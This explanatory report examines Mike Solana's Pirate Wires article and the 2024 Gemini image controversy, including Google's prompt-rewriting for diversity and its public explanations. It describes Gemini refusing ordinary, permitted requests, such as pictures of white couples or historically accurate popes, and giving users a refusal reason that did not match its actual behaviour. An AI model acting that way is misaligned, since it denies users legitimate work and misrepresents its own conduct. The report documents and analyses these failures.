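# Pirate Wires' "Google's Culture of Fear" and the 2024 Gemini image controversy

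## How Gemini's image tool failed in February 2024, and how Google explained it

Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* appeared in early March 2024 in Pirate Wires, a technology and politics outlet he founded. It drew attention because it cited anonymous Google employees to describe, in detail and by Solana's account for the first time, how the company's Gemini chatbot had come to draw Black and Asian Nazi soldiers while refusing requests for pictures of white people. Solana blamed absent leadership and a bureaucracy devoted to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning policies on how social groups are represented and treated.

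### How a chatbot makes a picture

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text, so when a user asked Gemini for a picture in early 2024, the chatbot passed the request (called a prompt) to a separate text-to-image model. Tom's Guide's *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E — now Google Bard can generate images* identified that model at launch as Imagen 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Most text-to-image models use diffusion, which starts from random visual noise and removes it in many small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the description. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so two people who type the same words can get quite different results. The chatbot can also change the user's words before the image model receives them, and the user may not see the changes.

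Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. The model learns which visual features go with which words, including features the captions don't mention. Suppose 70 of every 100 training pictures captioned "doctor" show men. A model that matched these proportions would draw men 70 percent of the time. A model that produces the best fit to the word will lean toward the most typical doctor in the collection, and may draw men more than 70 percent of the time.

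Considerable evidence supports the existence of such skew. Adi Robertson's Verge article *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* cited a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of color every time. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) summarizes academic audits that found similar skew in the image generators Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that the problem persists. When prompts didn't specify age, sex or race, every model tested drew too many people under 40, and most drew too many white people. One model, SANA, produced very young white women more than 60 percent of the time. Chinese models skewed the same way as Western ones.

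An image model always has a default, which is what it produces when the user hasn't said what they want. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports tests of "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases on one image model from Google and one from OpenAI. Both models had strong defaults for sex, race and skin tone, but their defaults differed. So a developer who leaves the model alone has still chosen a default, which is whatever the training pictures happened to contain.

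A developer who wants an image model to show a different mix of people can intervene at several points. Better training data is the thorough remedy, but it is expensive. Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of pictures for its Firefly model, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. Tuning, which is further adjustment of a model after its main training, costs less. Prompt rewriting is cheaper still. Software changes or expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, so that "a doctor" might become "a South Asian woman doctor" in one picture and "an elderly Black doctor" in the next. OpenAI had already done this in ChatGPT when it released DALL-E 3. Platformer argues for the practice on the grounds that a chatbot's users are spread around the world and theChatbot has no information about who is asking, so showing a range of people makes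 it more likely that the user will like something in the first batch.

That case holds for open-ended prompts, such as "a person walking a dog", which neither state nor imply traits such as race or sex, but it fails for constrained prompts, such as "a German soldier in 1943", whose wording or historical setting limits who should appear. A rule that adds variety to every picture of a person will improve many answers to open-ended prompts and spoil the answers to constrained ones, unless the system can tell them apart. Some prompts fall between the two. "An American woman" names a real and very mixed population, and as Robertson observed, it is not obvious how a few invented portraits should represent it.

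### From launch to pause

Google introduced image generation on 1 February 2024 in Bard, which it renamed Gemini later that month. Google's announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, offered the feature free, in English, in most countries. It described limits on violent, offensive or sexually explicit content, filters against pictures of named people, and invisible watermarks to mark the images as artificial, but did not mention race or sex.

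Complaints spread on X in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee posted images Gemini had made for prompts such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", which appeared to show overwhelmingly people of color, and wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Other users, many on the political right, then tried historical subjects, and the images that went viral showed Black Founding Fathers, a female pope, non-white Vikings, and Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Axios reported in *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) that Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational".

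According to a New York Times article that the Bangkok Post reprinted, Gemini refused when the user first asked for a German soldier in 1943, but produced the pictures when he tried again with "Solidier" for "Soldier". This suggests that the refusal depended on the wording of the request, and that whatever blocked the correctly spelled version did not affect who appeared in the picture once a request got through.

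Users also complained about refusals. They found that Gemini would draw Chinese or Black couples but not white ones. In screenshots, the chatbot replied that it was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", to avoid harmful stereotypes. That rule would also have excluded the Chinese and Black couples, so the message cannot have accurately described what the system was doing.

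Google responded in a post on X on Wednesday 21 February, conceding "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". It added that producing a wide range of people was generally a good thing, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. He said historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that Google would tune the system further to accommodate them. The variety was therefore deliberate, but Krawczyk conceded that Google had applied it to the wrong prompts. On 22 February, Google paused all image generation of people.

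### What reporters could reproduce

The public mostly saw screenshots, which do not prove what the user typed or how many attempts it took. The Associated Press reported on 23 February that it could not verify the prompts behind the pictures of a Black Founding Father and of Black and Asian Nazi-era soldiers.

Several reporters tried the tool before the pause, with mixed results. Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February and got group portraits of almost exclusively white men. But for "a US senator from the 1800s", Gemini offered results it called diverse, and some of the senators looked like Black or Native American women. (No woman sat in the Senate until 1922, and the first to do so was white.) The desktop version produced no images of Nazi-era German soldiers or of an American president from the 1800s. A colleague of Robertson's who used the mobile app did get images of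 German soldiers from 1943, who appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson was also able to get images of Vikings, though one Verge reporter was not.

Engadget's staff also asked Gemini for images of the Founding Fathers and of popes through the ages, and both times it showed people of color in the roles. When they asked it to make the popes historically accurate, it refused to produce anything, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

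Two newsrooms entered much the same request and got different images of the Founding Fathers. Random variation could explain the difference, as could changes by Google, which had said it was working on the problem immediately. Each newsroom tried only a few prompts, and nobody outside Google measured how often the failures occurred. The results do show that the historical errors were real and that an ordinary request could trigger them.

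Gemini's refusals to draw white people have had less independent testing. When AP tested Gemini on Friday 23 February, it declined to depict the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, but those are political subjects, and the ban on pictures of people was already in force. The better evidence for the refusals is that Google did not dispute them.

### Google's explanations

The fullest account came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine and other businesses, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had wanted the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want that. He added that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular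 cultural or historical context, should get exactly that.

Raghavan then gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the pictures of non-white Nazis. Separately, the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended". It misclassified harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them, which explains the missing white couples. Raghavan wrote that Google had intended neither result and had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told AP that this disclaimer was disappointing from a company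 with so much data and experience.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a shorter version of the same explanation at a trade fair in Barcelona on 26 February. He said a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). He hoped to have the tool back within weeks, but it took until August.

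By then the argument had moved on to Gemini's written answers, after users posted one in which it would not say whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm to society. Investors had noticed as well: Solana put the fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than $70 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, put it at $90 billion. On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent staff a memo about both text and images. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, published it in full, and Google confirmed that it was genuine. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and that the company "got it wrong". He promised:

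- structural changes
- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
- robust evaluations and red-teaming, which means testing a system before release by trying to make it fail
- technical recommendations

Pichai did not say what caused the failure, who was responsible, or what the structural changes would be. But the items on launches and red-teaming imply he thought Google's checks before release had been too weak.

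"We definitely messed up on the image generation", Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 2 March, in unscripted remarks at a gathering of programmers at AGI House in California. He attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing. In the transcript that Ben's Bites published as *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, Brin also said that Google had not fully understood why its text model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He added that any company's text model would give some strange, far-left answers if people pushed it hard enough. He estimated that a week of fixes had made Gemini at least 80 percent better on the cases Google had tested, but he did not describe those cases.

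Albergotti broadly accepted this account. He thought nobody at Google had intended to make the pope a woman, and that the fault lay in the guardrails around the model, which engineers could fix. That is plausible for the historical pictures, but Raghavan's post is less convincing as an explanation of the refusals. A finished model becomes more cautious only if someone retrains it, changes its instructions or tightens a filter. Raghavan did not say which of these had happened or when, or why the extra caution affected requests for white couples but not Chinese ones. He also wrote only of "tuning", which could mean further training, prompt rewriting or both, although Platformer had attributed the trouble to prompt rewriting the day before.

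The statistician Nate Silver, in a post of 23 February that Ben Thompson reproduced in the newsletter Stratechery, argued that asking for Vikings or ice hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case", and wondered how a company of Google's size had approved something so predictable. Brin's answer would explain the approval if nobody had tried such prompts before launch, but that would be remarkable, since reporters with no inside knowledge found the fault within days of looking. The other possibility, which Solana's sources alleged, is that people at Google knew about the fault and the feature was released anyway.

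## What "Google's Culture of Fear" reported

Solana had taken a side in the argument over Gemini before he interviewed anyone at Google. He is the chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel. He started Pirate Wires as a single newsletter in the summer of 2020 because he disagreed with how the press was covering San Francisco, and it grew into a small media company with a paywall. Pirate Wires regularly criticizes diversity programs. Zoë Bernard of Business Insider listed "DEI activists at Google" and "DEI at large" among the outlet's adversaries, along with Disney and the head of NPR, in a passage that Longreads reprinted in *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024).

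Solana owns Pirate Wires, which earns its income from subscriptions, advertising and sponsorships, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Pirate Wires*. The company publishes no detailed accounts. Founders Fund and Thiel have also funded it. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) wrote that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, but he did not name the investors. He says the company is fully independent. In the same letter, he argued that readers trust writers who admit their biases, and urged people in technology to stop giving scoops to "journalists who hate you" and give them to Pirate Wires.

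### How the article came about

Solana published his first article on Gemini on 21 February 2024. The next day, just after Google announced its pause, he asked Google employees in a Pirate Wires newsletter to write to him, saying he was "dying to get a better sense of the company's culture". The same newsletter blamed Google's "DEI bureaucracy" for embarrassing its best engineers, so employees who were content with the company's diversity policies had little reason to reply.

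Solana later described "a flood of Googlers eager to speak", including managers on almost every major product and staff in engineering, sales, trust and safety, publicity and marketing. He named none of them and did not say how many there were. So when he wrote that "almost everyone" or "every manager" told him something, he was referring to an unknown number of people who had chosen to talk to Pirate Wires.

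The article dates from the week of 4 March 2024. Solana wrote that Pirate Wires had published Pichai's memo "last week", and Pichai sent the memo on Tuesday 27 February. The article is therefore later than the piece on Google's AI that Wiseman (2024), in *‘If I Die, They’re Dying with Me’*, promoted to readers of The Free Press on 28 February. When Solana published, Raghavan's explanation had been public for more than a week, and Platformer had already pointed to prompt rewriting. Solana added a description of the system that did the rewriting.

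(Solana later claimed more than this. In his July letter he wrote that Pirate Wires was the first outlet to cover the Gemini failure, and that the mainstream press might otherwise have ignored it. The second part is hard to believe, since The Verge was testing the tool on the day his first article appeared.)

### The reported rewriting system

Solana described the system "roughly", and attributed his account of Gemini's failure to people close to the project. In his version a request for a picture goes through these steps:

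1. The user types the request in the chat window, and the chat model recognises that it calls for an image.
2. The chat model sends the request to a smaller language model, which exists only to rewrite prompts in line with Google's diversity rules.
3. The smaller model turns the request into several more detailed descriptions and sends them to the text-to-image model.
4. The text-to-image model checks the descriptions against ordinary safety rules, which cover such things as self-harm, children and real people.
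5. It draws the pictures.
6. It checks the pictures against the safety rules again and returns them to the user.

His example is a user who types "show me an auto mechanic". The smaller model might rewrite this as "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing" for one picture, "an African American female auto mechanic holding a wrench" for another, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat for a third. The user specified only a job. The model added a race to every description, a sex to one, and clothes, tools and a facial expression, which make the pictures look less alike.

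Solana reported that Google trained the smaller model to do this using LoRA and synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model writes. That other model, the third language model in his account, worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. Solana did not detail the procedure, but developers usually give a large model the long instruction and thousands of sample requests, then collect its rewritten versions. They then train a small model on the pairs of original and rewritten requests until it produces similar rewrites without seeing the instruction. This saves money because the system no longer has to process several pages of rules for every image request.

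Microsoft researchers introduced LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, in 2021 as an efficient way to adjust a finished model. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary retraining can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction, giving W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 percent as many. The method suits narrow habits, such as rewriting requests in a particular way, and developers can quickly replace the correction if they dislike the result.

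Raghavan's post blamed "tuning", which was ambiguous. If Solana's description is right, Google tuned a small model to rewrite prompts, so "tuning" and "rewriting" would describe the same measure.

### How the system could produce a Black Nazi

Solana's description makes it easy to trace a historical prompt through the system, though he did not do so himself. The following trace is an illustration, not a record of anything Gemini did.

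A user asks for "a German soldier in 1943". The chat model identifies this as a request for a picture and passes it to the rewriter. The rewriter was trained on examples like the mechanic to turn a request for one person into requests for several people of different backgrounds, so it produces descriptions such as "a Black German soldier in 1943 in a grey uniform" and "an Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943". The safety check passes these because they involve no self-harm, children or real people, and none of the reported checks covers historical accuracy. The text-to-image model draws what the descriptions specify, and the second check passes the pictures for the same reasons. The user sees only the original request, and so concludes that the image model itself got the Wehrmacht wrong.

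The fault here would lie in the rewriter rather than the image model. The remedy would be to train the rewriter on constrained prompts as well, with examples in which the right rewrite leaves race and sex alone. Google's preamble may have included an exception for such prompts that the small model failed to learn, or it may have included no exception. Solana did not publish the preamble, so readers can't tell which from his article.

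It also doesn't establish how often the rewriter asked for white people. The three mechanics in his example all belong to other groups, but he ended the list with "etc." A rewriter that rotated through every group would put white people among Zulu warriors as well as Black people among Vikings. One that left white people out would better fit Solana's charge that Gemini "erased white people from human history". The images of German soldiers that Gemini produced for a Verge reporter included an apparently white man, so white people were not excluded entirely.

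Solana's account of how the system worked explains the historical pictures much better than the refusals to show white couples, which were closer to the center of his complaint. His list of safety rules includes nothing about race, and a request for a white couple should have gone through the rewriter like any other, yet Gemini refused it. Either the chat model turned these requests down before passing them on, or a filter that his sources did not mention did so.

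### "Half of our engineering hours"

In the article, Solana told a person close to the safety architecture that there were "three entire models all kind of designed for adding diversity", and asked whether diversity was, in a way, the product. The source replied, "Yes, we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this."

Solana's phrase "three entire models" doesn't fit his own description, which involves four: the chat model, the rewriter, the model that wrote the rewriter's training examples, and the image model. Gemini would have used the chat and image models with or without a diversity policy. Only the rewriter added diversity on every request, and Google had used the example-writing model beforehand to build it.

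The source's estimate of half the engineering hours is a guess, which he qualified with "probably." "We" could mean the few engineers who built the rewriter, the staff who worked on image safety, or everyone on Gemini. Half would be unremarkable, even low, for the engineers who built the rewriter, but astonishing for Gemini as a whole. "This" is also ambiguous, because the source worked on a safety system that screened for self-harm and pictures of children as well, and he may have counted that work too.

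### Warnings and isolated teams

People close to the project told Solana that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team understood the diversity measures badly damaged even harmless results. If so, Brin's explanation that Google had not tested thoroughly is at best incomplete, since somebody had found the problem. But Solana did not report who gave the warnings, when, or what the team replied, and he quoted no document. In his summary at the top of the article, he states the claim as "Google knew", which goes further than a warning to one team.

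His sources said the Responsible AI team was the system's real champion, though product staff embraced it throughout. They described Trust and Safety, the group that sets and enforces rules on harmful content, as pragmatic. But according to the article, the Trust and Safety staff who worked on generated content were separate from the rest of the company and did not build on the Search team's long-established policies. The article also reported that Gemini's developers lost or ignored offers of help from people on other teams, and that by the time it was published, the Search team was as frustrated as everyone else.

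### Solana's explanation

Solana's argument gives DEI a smaller role than much of his language suggests. He asked whether the story could be as simple as managers in the grip of DEI, and answered that it was "to a certain extent", and on some teams far more than on most. He then called it "only a symptom" of two larger problems.

One is the innovator's dilemma, the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for the position of a successful company whose new technology undermines its existing business. Google makes most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results. A chatbot that answers the question gives people less reason to look at those results, so Google has cause to hesitate over a technology it is well able to build. This may explain why Gemini was, in Solana's view, "grossly inferior" to its competitors, but not why it generated images of non-white Vikings.

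Solana thought the other problem, that "nobody's in charge", was probably more important. He wrote that most employees could not tell whether the company answered to its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to the board or to Pichai. An engineer pointed him to the company's 2024 goals, which included "improve knowledge" and "build a Google that's extraordinary" but named no product. Search profits had protected everyone from the consequences. Human resources was one of the few departments that reached all of the company's isolated teams, and Solana considered it far more political than any other. He argued that its activists flourished because no one with power offered any other direction.

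Solana's explanation centers on fear. He wrote that almost everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear". By this they meant that employees were afraid to object to diversity policies or to challenge any of the processes that slowed them down, and that outside promotion season most were afraid to be noticed at all. "I think it's impossible to ship good products at Google," a senior engineer told him. The stronger performers he interviewed all wanted the company to fire more people, and said that firing someone took about a year. One engineer thought Google could lose half its staff without any effect. Solana also conceded that most employees seemed happy. They rated Google highly on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, mostly for its free food and work-life balance.

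This is a plausible account of how a bad feature gets released when a team hears a warning, nobody has clear authority to delay the launch, and those who object keep quiet. The link from human resources to Gemini is much weaker. Solana's sources traced the rewriting system to the Responsible AI team and product staff, and he reported nothing that human resources did to the image tool. He came closest when he remarked that product managers are "meant to consult" activist working groups on new products, but he did not say that any such group had advised on Gemini. None of his sources could name a person responsible for the failure.

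### Language, hiring and promotion

The strength of the evidence for the allegations about daily life at Google varies considerably. Solana had screenshots for the language rules, which told engineers to avoid "build ninja" as cultural appropriation, "nuke the old cache" as a military metaphor, "sanity check" as disparaging to people with mental illness, and "dummy variable" as disparaging to people with disabilities. He called this "an insistence", but did not say whether anyone got into trouble for ignoring the rules. He also cited a 9 January email about the Greyglers, a group for employees over 40, which was changing its name because not everyone over 40 has grey hair. Google had hired an outside consultant to find a new name.

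Other claims rest on what individuals told him. An engineer said Google had "strongly encouraged" him to add one of 15 sets of pronouns to his company profile, and that he complied for fear of retribution. A military veteran said the leader of a team he hoped to join had turned him down over drinks because she "just couldn't do the 'military thing'". A right-leaning product manager kept quiet about his politics to protect his career.

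The most serious allegations concern race and sex in hiring and promotion. One employee who was up for promotion said his manager told him, "We're going to focus on people of color", and later admitted that the employee should have been promoted. Three people told Solana similar stories, and he noted that Shaun Maguire, a former investor at Google's venture capital arm, had just publicly made a similar allegation. Every manager he interviewed described resistance when the preferred candidate was a white man, even if that candidate was clearly better qualified. Everyone he spoke with knew of a promotion that was not based on merit.

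US law forbids employers to base promotions on race or sex, so these stories describe possible grounds for lawsuits. Solana gave no names, dates, teams or personnel records that would let an outsider check the stories, and a disappointed candidate rarely knows how the rival's record compared. The manager's reported admission is stronger evidence than the other accounts because it would have come from the person who handled the case. Solana recorded no reply from Google to the allegations and did not say whether he asked for one.

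### The memo and the forecasts

Solana called Pichai's memo "a startling display of cowardice" because Pichai promised to restore the public's trust without describing what had violated it. One engineer compared Pichai to Steve Ballmer, the former Microsoft chief executive, and blamed him for failed products and excessive hiring. Solana added that employees regularly mocked Pichai on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes.

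In the Pirate Wires newsletter the week of the memo, Nork relayed Solana's report that people inside Google agreed with the left-wing press about what had gone wrong. "Google's Culture of Fear" attributed this view to the Gemini team, citing several sources. It reported that the team thought the problem was the images of Black and Asian Nazis, which upset people of color, and not the disappearance of white people. The team may have held this view, but Google's public position went further, since Raghavan had acknowledged the refusals as a separate fault.

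Solana predicted "further clownery and failure" because of this supposed misdiagnosis. In support, he claimed that Google had not won a new product category since Gmail, and listed its defeats in cloud computing, social networking and augmented reality. He left out the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, which Google released in 2008 and which each became the most widely used of its kind in the world. He had a stronger case that Google had held an enormous lead in AI through DeepMind and had let several newer companies overtake it.

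He thought only a "talented and ferocious manager" could rescue the company, and expected that Brin would "likely soon step up", but didn't say when or in what role. His bleakest forecast was that if Google lost the contest in AI, and AI then replaced search, the company would become obsolete, its best people would leave, and what remained would be "a giant, slowly shrinking pile of cash".

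## How the account compares with other evidence

Google does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Solana's article. Company spokespeople did deny a former investor's complaints about promotion at Google Ventures and a former employee's story about the launch of Bard, but neither denial concerned the rewriting system or the warnings that Solana described. Google's silence is weak evidence either way, because large companies often ignore anonymous testimony and Solana does not mention asking Google for comment.

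### Prompt rewriting

The claim that Google rewrote users' prompts has the best outside support. About two weeks before Solana published, Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) found that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before the prompt reached the image model. It relied partly on a user on X who said he had talked Gemini into describing the system, which is poor evidence alone because a chatbot may invent an answer about its own workings. But the practice had precedents. OpenAI began adding words like "Black" and "female" to image prompts in July 2022, and Ars Technica had noticed something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023. Bloomberg also reported in February 2024 that Google had applied a technical fix for bias. Platformer advertised a podcast interview with Hassabis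 as covering "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity", though that is the newsletter's wording, not his.

Users also found what look like the added words. One asked Gemini to draw the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker started by eight white men. According to Know Your Meme, Gemini refused, citing its policy on pictures of people, and offered a written description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. Other users said they asked for a medieval English king "with a sign that says" and ended the prompt there, so that any words the software added would appear on the sign. They said the signs showed racial descriptions they had never typed.

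In the Anchorage Daily News (2024), Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who once co-led a team at Google, suggested a possible explanation other than rewriting. Google might generate ten pictures, measure the skin tone of the people in them, and show the user the four with the darkest skin. This could work for "a person walking a dog", but ranking can only choose among pictures the image model has already produced. If the unaltered model produced a non-white German soldier of 1943 once in every 100 tries, a batch of ten would contain two or more about 0.4 percent of the time. The images a Verge reporter obtained appeared to include both a Black man and an Asian woman, so something had probably changed the description before the model produced them.

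The accounts differ on how Google implemented the diversity rules. Ars Technica supposed that Google had put them in a system prompt, the standing written instructions that a developer gives a model. Solana described a separate small model trained for the job. Users would see the same pictures either way, so their tests can't show which design Google used. The Fairchild reply fits the system prompt slightly better, because in Solana's version the rewritten description goes to the image model, and the chat model has no obvious way to see the added words and mistake them for the user's. But Solana offered his account only "roughly", so his sources may have left out a step.

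Solana is the only source for the separate rewriter, the LoRA training, the synthetic examples, the "three entire models" and the estimate that half the engineering hours went to diversity. Raghavan's post uses the word "tuning", which is consistent with these claims but doesn't confirm them.

Solana's wider charge, that Gemini erased white people, is harder to check. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged some skepticism about claims that the problem went beyond historical figures, because its staff could not replicate them. It also reported that some journalists said Gemini had refused prompts for Black people as well as white people. Refusals for both groups would fit Raghavan's explanation that the model had become too cautious about race in general. A rule that treated the two groups differently would much better explain the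 screenshots in which Gemini drew Black couples but refused to draw white ones. Both patterns may have occurred, on different days or with different wording, and nobody has published counts showing which was more common.

### DEI culture as the cause

About two weeks after Solana's article, The Free Press published *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), in which former Google employees gave similar accounts. The article reported that these employees felt discouraged from hiring white men, and that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even the smallest software fixes. David Kiferbaum, a business manager at Google from 2015 to 2023, said colleagues began asking for "diverse candidates" after 2017, the year Google fired the engineer James Damore over a memo criticizing its diversity policies. He took the phrase to mean applicants who were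 not white or not straight.

The most detailed testimony came from Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google Ventures from 2016 to 2019. Maguire said that a diversity working group there demanded at least two more female general partners, one of them within six months, and that about 20 of the firm's 80 employees threatened to quit if leadership refused. He said the chief executive gave in and hired a woman who wasn't qualified. Maguire had a personal interest, because he had been promised the rank of general partner after three years. A Google Ventures spokesperson called his claims about his time there "baseless and factually inaccurate" and said the firm hired and promoted solely on merit and ability.

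Maguire and Kiferbaum gave their names, which none of Solana's sources did. But Maguire isn't a new witness, since Solana had already cited him. He left Google more than four years before the image tool existed, and Kiferbaum also left before its release. Their accounts make it more believable that some Google managers pushed hard on race and sex in hiring, but don't connect those managers to the image tool. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, told Block and Reingold that the model simply reflects the people who trained it. That comes closer to linking Google's staff to the tool, but it would be true of any company's model.

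The precedents also raise a problem for this explanation. OpenAI and Meta apparently added diversity to prompts before Google did, so a culture peculiar to Google isn't needed to explain the decision. OpenAI's early results were clumsy too, as Ars Technica recalled, and the company refined them over time. Google's case is odd because it released such a blunt version a year and a half after a competitor had publicly run into the same trouble.

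Solana's claim about fear at Google has some independent support. An essay in the technology newsletter Big Technology, by a writer who was also a Google shareholder, complained that executives had become inaccessible and that employees could no longer ask questions that had once been acceptable. The writer saw Gemini as a product of that decline. Another Big Technology piece, which ran as TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google*, argued that culture-war accounts give Google's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit". That criticism applies more to the headline of Solana's article than to its argument, which also treated disorder as more important than ideology.

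### Haste as the cause

Several sources blamed the schedule. According to Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*, sources inside Google told The Verge that the bad responses got past testing because the company was hurrying to release products. They also said Google had used an older image model instead of Gemini itself to launch the feature sooner. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly "in the time available". Willner was guessing from outside Google, though his job at OpenAI gave him relevant experience.

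WIRED's 2025 investigation has the broadest sourcing, with interviews of more than 50 current and former employees. It reported that reviewers had asked for more time before the image tool's release and had urged Google to block images of people. This is the best outside support for Solana's claim that the Gemini team received warnings, but it doesn't fully match that claim. Reviewers might want to block images of people for many reasons, including fake photographs, sexual images and ordinary stereotypes, so their advice doesn't prove that anyone had seen the tool generate a Black Nazi before launch. It does suggest that some staff were willing to object and that someone with more authority overruled them.

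In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, a former high-level Google employee makes a complaint that sounds like the reverse of Solana's. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and according to this source it stopped caring about fairness, bias and ethics altogether. The source said reviewers had judged Bard unsafe to release, but the director of the review group edited their responses and sent the product to leadership anyway. The director defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that previews did not typically go through the usual review steps. A Google spokesperson told Fox Business that these were "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and misdescribed how the company launches AI products.

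Most of that story concerns Bard's release in 2023, not the image tool, but its description of Google's review process is more useful here. Employees submitted products for review through an online form that set no deadlines and sent no alerts, and some reviewers had no technical background. Product teams could refuse a request to test for fairness because they answered to different managers. Promotions depended on launches. If this is accurate, it supports Solana's picture of isolated teams with nobody clearly in charge, and it comes from a source who thought Google cared too little about bias rather than too much.

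### Was more ethics work the remedy?

Mitchell, who had suggested the ranking mechanism, argued in Time that Google had applied the lessons of AI ethics badly. She wrote that a competent team begins by listing the ways people will foreseeably use and misuse a system, then asks how it should behave in each case. A request for a historical scene calls for a different response from a request for a varied group of imaginary people, but Gemini seemed to treat both as the same use. Mitchell thought the developers had correctly foreseen that pictures full of white people would be a problem, partly because the public relations risk was obvious. Google's photo service had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google had faced no similar scandal over failing to tell contexts apart, and it didn't do that subtler work.

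Mitchell's explanation for the gap, which she called "my guess", was that the people best at foreseeing uses had too little power. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, similarly argued that Google had ethics staff but ignored them. Mitchell is an expert on the subject, but she is not neutral, since Google fired her and her proposal would give people in her profession more influence. Solana's sources also complicate her guess, because they named the Responsible AI team as the main champion of the diversity measures. Both accounts could be true if that team had enough influence to get the rewriting built but not enough to get it tested, or if it never asked for the tests.

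One objection to this whole argument is that skill helps only if the team aims to give users what they ask for. Mitchell's proposal has that aim, since it calls for working out whether the user wants history or variety and responding accordingly. But an equally skilled team that regarded a request for a white couple as suspect would build a more polished system for refusing it, with fewer embarrassing screenshots. The objection doesn't matter much for the historical pictures, because nobody has given a plausible reason for wanting pictures of Asian women in the Wehrmacht, and better testing would have caught them. It matters a good deal for the refusals, because although Raghavan wrote after the outcry that users who specify a type of person should get it, Google has not shown what its instructions said before.

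### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true together because they answer different questions. Image models' skew toward white people explains why Google wanted a correction. The company's commitment to diversity, or its fear of bad publicity, explains which correction it wanted. Haste explains why it used a quick fix and an older image model. Weak authority and a fear of speaking up would explain why requests for more time failed. If any one of these had been absent, Gemini might never have produced images of Black Founding Fathers, so asking which was "the" cause is partly asking which one Google should have fixed.

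The Fox source and Solana's source on engineering hours conflict less than they seem to. A company in a hurry could cut time-consuming fairness testing but keep a quick patch that protected it from one familiar accusation. The Fox source said that Google's risk assessments had shifted from harm to users toward risk to the business.

Some of the claims are incompatible. The reported warnings before launch are hard to reconcile with Brin's account of insufficient testing. If everyone at Google had been too frightened to object, reviewers would not have urged the company to block pictures of people. A weaker version of Solana's claim could still be true, in which some people objected, others kept quiet, and the objections had no effect.

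### What became of the forecasts

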